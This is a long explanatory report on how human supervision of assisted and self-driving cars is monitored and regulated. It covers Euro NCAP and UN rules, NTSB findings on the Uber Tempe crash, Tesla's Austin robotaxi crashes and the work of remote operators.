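| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What it asks for |
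|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP safety rating | Voluntary; current protocol dated July 2026 | Detect one look away of 3 to 4 s, 10 s away in 30 s (or an equivalent method), and phone use |
| Euro NCAP assisted-driving grade | Voluntary, published separately | Similar, but the limit for one look can rise to 4.5 s in easy conditions |
| IIHS partial-automation rating | Voluntary; protocol published March 2024 | Track head and eyes accurately, detect a phone-like object in the hand, resist attempts to defeat the system |
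| EU distraction-warning rule | Compulsory for new models since 2024 and all new vehicles since July 2026 | Warn about long looks away, in manual driving as well as with partial automation |
| UN Regulation 171 | Approval rule for Level 2 systems, in countries that apply it | Escalate alerts on a fixed schedule, then have the car respond by itself |
| US federal standard | None | Nothing |

Euro NCAP's current scheme began in January 2026 as part of a wider overhaul. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, describes the overhaul as Euro NCAP's most significant in over a decade (*Euro NCAP*, 2026). Driver monitoring is worth up to 25 points. The system must switch on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to turn it off with one quick press or make it less sensitive.

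Only 7.5 of those points are for warnings. The other 17.5 are for interventions, most of which make the car's safety systems more sensitive. Within one second of the driver looking away, the car should be ready to warn of a collision or brake automatically at least 0.2 seconds sooner than for an attentive driver. In San Antonio this would have taken effect four seconds before impact and stayed on, because the driver never looked back for the full second needed to end it. At that speed, a car travels nearly 7 metres in 0.2 seconds. But the added sensitivity probably would not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's emergency braking never identified the Honda as a hazard.

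In its assisted-driving grade, Euro NCAP also scores a car on both how well it assists the driver and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and the lower score limits the result. A car that earns 90 points for assistance but only 60 for engagement gets 60, so better steering does not raise its result unless its monitoring improves too. Systems that detect hands by torque alone earn no points for hands-on monitoring.

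The EU's distraction rule sets a legal minimum. As adopted in 2023, it required a warning after 3.5 seconds of distraction above 50 km/h and after 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. In March 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted a version for wider use by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

UN Regulation 171 deals specifically with Level 2 systems. Its original text, published by EUR-Lex, requires a car to escalate to a sound or vibration within three seconds of first asking the driver to look at the road. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must start its own response within another 10 seconds. A car could therefore travel for 13 seconds after the first request, or about 470 metres at 130 km/h, before it began to respond.

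The regulation also requires the car to lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip, no later than the second time it starts this response. Manufacturers must also report at least once a year how often the response occurs and how far their cars drive with the system on. US regulators do not collect that mileage.

### The NTSB's 2026 recommendations

The United States has no standard for driver monitoring despite years of requests. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop one together. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown a lack of interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to proceed alone. NHTSA presented some early research results that November but had made no regulatory progress by March 2026.

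The NTSB then replaced its earlier requests with a more specific one. It recommended that NHTSA require monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving, with three minimum abilities:

- warning about short looks away that add up over a longer period;
- telling a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it;
- timing the first and later alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible.

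It asked Ford to make the same three changes in its new vehicles. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car to go, but neither of these requests covers cars already on the road.

The NTSB made its other three new recommendations to the federal government. It asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification and better recording of automation data. It asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers involved. The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new vehicles to detect alcohol impairment, noting that NHTSA had missed a legal deadline for a rule requiring this.

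The recommendations are not binding, and Ford's public reply to the investigation did not address the proposed changes. The recommendations also leave open the hardest choices, which are how many seconds to set for the limit and for the look back at the road. The San Antonio record shows that a rule about accumulated glances can work or fail depending on those numbers.

### Do alerts work?

Alerts are good at producing the response they measure, but the effect can be brief, as it was for the San Antonio driver.

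Such alerts can become routine. In an IIHS study cited by the NTSB (Mueller and others, 2025), drivers whose Level 2 system required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or roughly once every three minutes at motorway speed. Over about a month, alerts escalated beyond the first stage less and less often, evidently because drivers had learned what the system required. A driver who nudges the wheel as soon as a message appears will trigger fewer escalations without necessarily paying more attention to the road.

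In another IIHS trial, which Reagan and colleagues ran for four weeks, drivers using a lane-centring system showed more signs of disengagement at the end than at the start. In other studies the NTSB cites, the average and maximum times drivers looked away were longer with Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Later systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to spend considerably more time on other activities than earlier systems from the same maker did. The car's monitoring of the driver therefore has to improve along with the automation to keep drivers as attentive as before.

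These studies measured drivers' glances, their hands on the wheel and the car's warnings, so they cannot show how many crashes alerts prevent. Alerts probably prevent some, since long looks away from the road are dangerous and alerts shorten them. They do much less to weaken drivers' belief that the car will handle problems, which tends to grow stronger over a month of uneventful driving. Some drivers also deliberately get around the monitoring.

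### Hands on or hands off

Requiring hands on the wheel may help because the driver is physically ready to steer and may feel through the wheel what the system is doing. The first reason is consistent with the faster responses to silent failures that Lee and colleagues cite.

The second benefit is greater if the driver shares the steering, as in systems that let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching the automation off. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that making control easier to share made lane-keeping less precise but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the car is not steering perfectly, which discourages them from relying on it. Euro NCAP rewards cars that let the driver steer round a pothole without the assistance cutting out.

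Holding the wheel does not guarantee attention, though. Drivers in the experiments by Victor and colleagues still hit the obstacle with their hands on the wheel. A hands-free system with a good camera may monitor its driver better than a hands-on system that measures only torque. The best evidence favours using both a camera and a torque sensor, but carmakers sell hands-free driving because people want to let go of the wheel.

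Regulation is moving towards hands-free use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would let Level 2 systems operate at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A larger revision of Regulation 171, which went forward for a vote in June, would strengthen monitoring but allow more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative warned that this might bring Level 2 too close to full self-driving.

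China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one, but did not say whether such evidence existed.

### Phones, false alarms and privacy

Euro NCAP gives up to five points for detecting phone use, including a phone in the driver's lap or held to one side of the view through the windscreen, but it excludes the central part of that view. A car could therefore earn full marks without detecting a phone held directly between the driver's eyes and the road, which is close to what the NTSB thinks happened in Philadelphia.

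In December 2025, by contrast, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting while driving, and the driver must still supervise the system.

The argument for relaxing the rules in easy traffic is that drivers will accept strict monitoring more readily if it applies only when they are likely to be needed. Euro NCAP accepts a limited version of this argument, so its assisted-driving grade lets drivers look away for up to 4.5 seconds. However, the car decides when conditions are easy, so it may relax monitoring during a silent failure, when it has misjudged them. The San Antonio crash happened in apparently easy conditions, on a straight, dry, lit motorway in light traffic.

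The argument against strict alerts everywhere is that drivers stop listening to them or switch the system off. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) attributes some needless alerts to mirrors and instruments often being close to things unrelated to driving. If the camera cannot reliably tell which the driver is looking at, the system has to apply the same three-second limit to both, so it sounds more often when the driver is doing something useful. Seeing Machines sells monitoring technology and has an interest in promoting more accurate cameras, but the difficulty of distinguishing between glances at nearby objects is real.

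Euro NCAP tries to limit annoying warnings in several ways. It gives no points for warning drivers who look at mirrors or instruments, only for making the car's own defences more sensitive. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if the system is likely to put drivers off. It lets carmakers suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car still adjusts its defences. This may keep drivers from turning the system off, but it also removes the warnings from the people who need them most.

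Better monitoring also means collecting more information about the driver. The Fords stored a few seconds of gaze data and one photograph of the driver when a crash or hard braking triggered a recording. Some cars, chosen at random, also sent Ford a record of when the driver was looking at the road and which alerts sounded. Drivers had to agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, but could opt out later and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details for general analysis but can link data to a particular car for an investigation.

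The same records can protect or incriminate a driver. The San Antonio driver said he had definitely been paying attention, but his car's camera showed otherwise. The records can also be evidence against the manufacturer, since the gaze data showed how little it took to reset Ford's timer. However, the NTSB needed help from Ford and the monitoring system's supplier to read the data, so a driver who wanted to use the records in their own defence would depend on the manufacturer for access.

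## How are paid safety operators prepared, and when can they be removed?

A company that tests self-driving cars has more control over its safety monitors than a carmaker has over its customers. It can select, train and dismiss them, limit their hours and film them at work. Uber had these powers in 2018, but it supervised its operators so loosely that one could stream a television show on her phone during a test drive in which the car killed a pedestrian.

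### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, intended for Level 4 automation. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her.

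| Time before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | The car kept its speed; the operator had just looked down |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
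| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | The system recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| About 1 s | No change | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | No change | An alert sounded and the system began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | No change | The operator turned the wheel; the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

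The software never detected that Herzberg was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then treated her as stationary or, if it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, as travelling along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

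Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before the car responded to any hazard that required braking harder than about 0.7 g. The delay gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Like Ford, Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency stops and relied on the operator in real emergencies.

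Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also reproduced the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

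### What the operator and her employer were doing

Uber's rules banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put her phone 34% of the time. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

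That lap and the many before it had been uneventful. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This estimate is cautious by about a second, because the NTSB set aside the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. The car would have stopped within about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at full speed, so the operator could have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before the collision.

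Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. The change gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road and removed the colleague who might have objected to the operator using a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

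A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, it probably missed others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

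### Was the operator the cause?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to submit an application to test with an operator aboard.

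The argument for holding the operator most responsible is that she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. The NTSB ruled out lack of training, fatigue and impairment as factors.

Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, finds this ordering astonishing in *Death By Uber 4*. Green notes that the NTSB described people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation, then blamed a person for being poor at it. In Green's view, transportation agencies tend to call the last event before a crash its cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. If they instead ranked causes by who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death, Uber would rank well above the operator, who had a few seconds at most. Green also ranks Herzberg above the operator, because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

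Green is right that the label depends heavily on convention. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, but a statement of probable cause is easily read as doing so, and prosecutors later charged the operator. Some of Green's other arguments are weaker. Green says the operator could expect a timely takeover request, as a Level 3 user can, but Uber had told its operators to watch the road constantly and step in without being prompted. Inattention that grew during a dull drive also cannot fully explain the operator's phone use, because the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

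Uber's part in the crash matters more than the operator's for preventing the next one. Dismissing one operator would still have left a single person in each car, no automatic check on attention and a driving system that held back the brakes in an emergency. Uber had already dismissed nine people for using phones, and this operator still used hers.

### How companies select and train operators now

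The main guidance on operators is voluntary. SAE International published the first version of its road-testing standard, J3018, in 2015. The trade publisher Gardner Web says that this version largely left out backup drivers, although the NTSB found some guidance in it on their training and oversight. A 2019 revision covered them more fully and noted that an early prototype, which needs frequent correction, requires different skills from a mature one. The current scope, set out in SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers operators inside prototypes of Levels 3 to 5 but not people supervising from outside.

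The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which SAE International has drawn on in updating J3018, recommends at least three years' driving experience, three years without a serious violation, a drug test and a criminal background check. The consortium says interviewers should also look for people who like new technology but expect it to fail. It warns that an operator's job gets harder as the system improves.

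Training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to public roads. Trainees practise emergency manoeuvres by hand before they supervise the automation, and learn each sensor's weaknesses. In one useful exercise, the instructor causes a driving error without warning, for example by letting the car drift towards a kerb. Uber's closed-course training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers.

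Practising with planned faults should help operators recognise failures and respond to them. It may also make operators more willing to act, because people need less evidence of a hazard when hazards are common. But an operator who expects trouble on a test track may not expect it on the 74th lap of a familiar route.

The consortium recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, with work clearly divided and either person free to raise a concern. Above 25 mph, Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance called for either a second operator or enhanced training for an operator working alone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two people at speeds up to 25 mph, although the guidance did not require a second operator at those speeds.

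Uber also cut the time an operator could spend driving from ten hours a day to four hours per shift, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
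|---|---|---|
| Careful selection and drug tests | Sensible, but little direct evidence | The NTSB ruled out inexperience and impairment in Tempe |
| Training | Needed to operate the car safely | The Tempe operator had at least three weeks of it |
| Shorter shifts | Good laboratory evidence that attention fades | Most of the decline comes within about half an hour |
| Second operator | Plausible; the NTSB considered it an important safeguard | Two people can become complacent together |
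| Camera with live alerts | Good evidence that alerts bring the eyes back to the road | Cannot detect whether the operator has understood the scene |
| Separate emergency braking | Simulation and track tests of the Tempe crash | Misses some hazards, and can brake for nothing |

Live monitoring would probably have made the biggest difference to the operator's behaviour in Tempe. On the previous lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash, the operator looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds. A chime set to sound after several seconds would have gone off then, and a supervisor would have received a report. Private car owners get the chime too, but they have no supervisor who can take them off the road.

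The operator had been on the road for only 39 minutes, so shorter shifts would not have helped. Even the newer limit of two hours between breaks is much longer than the 20 to 35 minutes in which attention usually declines in vigilance experiments. Swapping seats every half hour would fit that research better, but it requires a second trained operator.

The most direct evidence is for the Volvo's own emergency braking, which did not depend on the operator. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority, so that both systems could run together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake hard to reduce the force of a crash.

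### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Harder braking can injure the people in the car. In 2024 and 2025, at least 24 test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered whiplash, sprains or other injuries from sudden braking and swerving. The figure comes from US workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained, as reported in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026).

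One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. In another, the steering wheel turned suddenly, caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Operators keep their hands close to the wheel so that they can take over quickly, but the wheel can then catch their hands when the software turns it.

BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, recorded 11 of the injuries in 2025. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that were not there.

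These figures do not give an injury rate because they leave out the hours or miles driven, but they show that a false alarm can injure someone even without a rear-end collision. The stop for the children may have been the right decision, but it would have jolted a passenger just as hard as a needless one. Needless stops may also teach operators to distrust the automation, or make them quicker to override it when it brakes for a good reason.

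### Tesla's monitors in Austin

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it normally put the monitor in the front passenger seat. It later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways. A monitor in the passenger seat could not reach the pedals and could at best grab the wheel from the side. The touchscreen had commands for stopping or pulling over. In videos of early rides, some monitors kept a hand by the door-release button, apparently so they could stop the car quickly.

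The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium adopted SAE International's definition of an in-vehicle test driver, which requires someone who can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear with the car's own controls. A monitor in the passenger seat does not meet this definition. They can stop a car that is creeping towards a pole, but cannot easily steer round a pedestrian or accelerate out of another vehicle's way.

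Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, then released them in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces all 17 descriptions and sorts the crashes by who or what was responsible for the movement that led to contact.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph; stationary in six | Cars ran into it from behind; a turning bus scraped its side |
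| The Tesla touched something while driving itself | 7 | 1 to 27 mph | A pole, a kerb, a chain, a parked tow truck, a dog |
| A remote driver was in control | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | A metal fence, a construction barricade |

Every car had a monitor aboard. The only person injured was a monitor, who reported minor pain after an SUV rear-ended the car.

These were mostly small bumps, but some were the kind a monitor should be able to prevent. In five of the seven crashes in the middle group, the car touched a fixed or parked object at 18 mph or less, and no puncture or running animal was involved. In one, the car reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph, and in another its left mirror clipped a parked tow truck at 4 mph. A monitor in the passenger seat is on the opposite side of the car from the left mirror and has a poor view behind. There is no mention in any of the seven accounts of the monitor trying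 to stop the car.

Tesla wrote the accounts, and their wording can favour the car. In one, the hitch of a trailer parked in a driveway "made contact with" the Tesla's mirror as the car drove past at 18 mph.

### One crash every 57,000 miles

A widely repeated estimate from early 2026 put Tesla's robotaxis at one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Human drivers in the independent study of Waymo's record crashed less than a quarter as often, about once every 250,000 miles.

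That comparison is misleading. The human figure covers crashes that people would normally report to the police, whereas companies testing automated vehicles must also tell NHTSA about many smaller ones, such as a car touching a kerb at 2 mph.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the IIHS tried to correct for this by judging which automated-vehicle crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that test. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, or one every 260,000 miles, which is close to the human rate.

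This corrected figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three crashes. A true rate anywhere between one crash every 90,000 miles and one every 1.3 million could have produced the same record by chance. Tesla's share of reportable crashes may also differ from the industry-wide 22%. The evidence does not show that Tesla's monitored cars were four times as dangerous as human drivers, or that they were as safe.

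Removing the crashes that other people caused would make the comparison worse unless we also removed them from the human figure, because human drivers get hit from behind at red lights too.

Even a precise crash rate for monitored cars would not measure how safely they drive alone. If monitors and remote staff prevented nine contacts for every one that the software caused, then without them there would have been 70 contacts in Austin instead of seven, or about one every 11,000 miles. If they prevented almost none, the cars would do about as well alone as their record suggests. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they had not.

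### What would have happened without the operator

Companies study disengagements, the occasions when the automation switches off or a person takes over, to help decide when operators can be removed. A raw count is not much use because some operators take over early out of caution and others take over to finish a shift. Uber asked its operators to sort their takeovers by pressing one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a possible hazard or "Autonomy" for odd behaviour that was not dangerous.

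California has required companies to report their disengagements every year. The NTSB cites a criticism by Koopman and Osyk that this could encourage companies to lower their counts by letting the system keep driving closer to the limit of what it can handle. A more cautious company that hands over control early will look worse.

A better method is to replay each takeover in simulation. Engineers start from the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the car, remove the operator's action and let the software continue. If the simulated car stops in time, the takeover was unnecessary. If it hits something, they estimate how serious the collision would have been and count it with the real ones.

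In 2020, Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator aboard. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate from one every 340,000 miles to one every 130,000, so the operators had made the cars look about 2.6 times as safe as they were on their own.

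The method depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's behaviour. If simulated drivers always brake for the robotaxi, the simulation will show a near miss where there would really have been a crash. It also cannot include failures that neither the operator nor the software noticed and that happened to end harmlessly.

### When the company can take the operator out

Before removing the operator, a company needs another way to do each part of the operator's job. The car must detect its own faults and reach a safe stop, and remote staff must be able to help it when it is stuck. The company also needs a way to find silent failures afterwards, since nobody in the car will report them. A safety case of the kind UL 4600 requires sets out the arguments that these measures are adequate and the evidence for each.

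Mileage alone is rarely enough to justify removing the operator. Even 800,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes happen less often than about once every 270,000 miles. The company also has to support its case with simulation, track tests and analysis of the times operators took over.

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether new software is ready to drive without an operator. They include the predicted rate of collisions at different levels of severity, performance in simulated and staged conflicts, compliance with traffic rules and handling of faults. In some tests, Waymo compares its software with a demanding standard, a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never impaired. Outsiders cannot check most of these decisions because Waymo does not publish all its pass marks and results.

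Companies also remove operators in stages. A company may start with a small area, low speeds and good weather, and carry its own employees before the public. Waymo began driving employees on Phoenix motorways without an operator in January 2024 and opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025. The employee trips had not revealed all the serious problems. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed motorway lanes, and the company had to withdraw from motorways.

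Waymo's overall record after removing its operators is nevertheless strong. By December 2025 its cars had driven about 171 million miles without operators, and Waymo calculated that they had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 38. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an air bag between August 2025 and March 2026, when Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. Many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

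At that rate, about one every 1.3 million miles, Tesla's cars would have had an average of 0.6 such crashes in their 800,000 monitored miles. They had one, in which the SUV hit a car from behind and the monitor was hurt. One crash is too few to tell whether Tesla's cars were as safe as Waymo's or several times worse.

### Tesla's path to the Cybercab

Tesla moved faster than Waymo, and began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026, seven months after the service opened. It extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April. Tesla does not appear to have published release criteria as detailed as Waymo's, or an analysis of what would have happened if its monitors had not stepped in. Richman mentions a former Tesla employee who called the robotaxi testing in Texas "dangerous" and complained of too little oversight. This is one person's allegation, but Tesla has released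 little that outsiders could use to check it.

Tesla can also study takeovers by its customers, who have driven billions of miles with the supervised version of the software. These could reveal rare failures that a small robotaxi fleet would never encounter. However, customers take over for many reasons and do not usually record which, and their software may differ from that in the robotaxis. Engineers would have to reconstruct what the car would have done in each case if the customer had not taken over, as Waymo did for takeovers by its trained operators.

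On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day and estimates that it covers 1,000 vehicles, though Tesla began the service with a small number of them.

*Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, and maintains that the rules on manual controls do not apply. NHTSA is examining the data behind the certification and how far it depends on treating some standards as inapplicable. Because the inquiry is about certification, even a result in Tesla's favour would not show that the software drives well enough to do without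 an operator.

The 17 published accounts provide no direct evidence about how the Cybercab performs, because they end in March, before it entered service, and all involve cars with a monitor aboard.

The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel also makes it harder to bring safety operators back. If Waymo finds a fault in its software, it can put an operator behind the wheel while it tests the repair on public roads. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel, tests its software in modified Toyota SUVs that have one. Tesla can run such tests in its ordinary cars, or perhaps fit temporary controls to a Cybercab, but an operator riding in a standard Cybercab could not take over the steering.

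## What can a remote operator do?

A remote operator can get a stuck car moving again but can do almost nothing to prevent an imminent crash. Most companies allow their remote staff only to advise the car, whose software can reject the advice. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Much of the public information about remote operators' work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who sent questions to seven companies in February 2026. Replying for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, Interiano compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Markey's staff drew on all seven replies for a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

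### A request for advice

Motional's reply to Markey describes what its robotaxis do when the lane for picking up a passenger is blocked. The car stops safely, then sends the company's remote centre in Las Vegas a description of the problem and a proposed plan. A remote assistant looks through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The car checks the road again before it moves, and stays put if something is in the way.

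Waymo's system assigns each request to an available assistant certified by the company for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the last passenger left a mess. Assistants take seconds to answer on average, and can then help any other car. Waymo says the car usually resolves its question before the assistant answers. In one of Waymo's published examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to ride through.

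The car can stay safe without the remote assistant, so a lost connection should only cause a delay. An Aurora lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A Motional car comes to a controlled stop or stays where it is, and the company can send someone to deal with it.

### A remote drive

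In August 2026 an empty Tesla robotaxi in Dallas stopped on a residential street with a concrete mixer lorry on its right and a parked SUV on its left. A remote operator took control and drove it forward.

Tesla's reply to Markey describes how such a rescue should go. The car's request joins a queue, and software assigns it to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto. The operator can give advice, change the route, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of this works, the operator may ask to drive. The car's software checks the connection and the car's condition before granting control, and the car must be stationary when the operator starts driving. The operator can then drive the car out at up to 10 mph, after which the automated system can resume the trip.

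Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that the car in Dallas touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. Tesla's software can block a handover to a remote operator and limits the car's speed and acceleration after one, but it did not prevent this contact. An operator who is driving makes the decisions that the car would make itself if the operator were only advising it.

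A lost connection is also more serious during a remote drive because the driver can no longer see the road. Tesla told Markey that it checks the connection beforehand, but did not say what the car does if the connection fails partway through. A car travelling at 10 mph can stop in less than two metres, so automatic braking would usually be enough.

Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo has built a much more limited tool for a similar purpose. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specialist in the US can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

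### Why a quarter of a second matters for steering

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote operator. Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers 13.4 metres a second, so in 250 milliseconds it goes

$$13.4 \times 0.25 \approx 3.4 \text{ metres}$$

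Someone steering over that connection would see the road as it looked when the car was 3.4 metres further back, and the car would travel another 3.4 metres before a command reached it. The delay also makes steering unstable. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it too far and then have to correct. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Driving slowly reduces the problem, since a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph covers only 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds.

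The scene around a stopped car can change while it waits for a remote assistant's advice, mostly because the assistant needs time to think. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers 1.7 metres during a 250-millisecond connection delay, but about 34 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to read a question and answer it. If Waymo moved all its foreign remote-assistance work to the US, each message would arrive only about a tenth of a second sooner. The car has to check the path again before acting on the advice, however fast the connection is.

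The companies say their cars don't depend on remote staff to avoid collisions. If the cars did, Markey's report would be right that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. A car that has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing, does need a prompt answer, but waiting a minute for an available assistant would do far more harm than a slow connection.

### Too late for a silent failure

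If a car does not detect its own failure, it sends no request for help. Waymo says its assistants do not watch cars to spot when they need to intervene. In a fleet with one assistant for every 43 cars, even if each assistant watched one car at a time, each car would be unwatched about 98% of the time on average.

Even a remote operator who happened to be watching would have very little time. In the earlier example of a stationary vehicle on a motorway, an attentive driver had about one second to spare. Sending the picture out and the command back at 250 milliseconds each way would take half of that second. A remote assistant also has no brake to press, and Tesla's operators cannot take control of a car moving faster than 2 mph.

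Remote staff usually become involved after an incident, as they did in a crash in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

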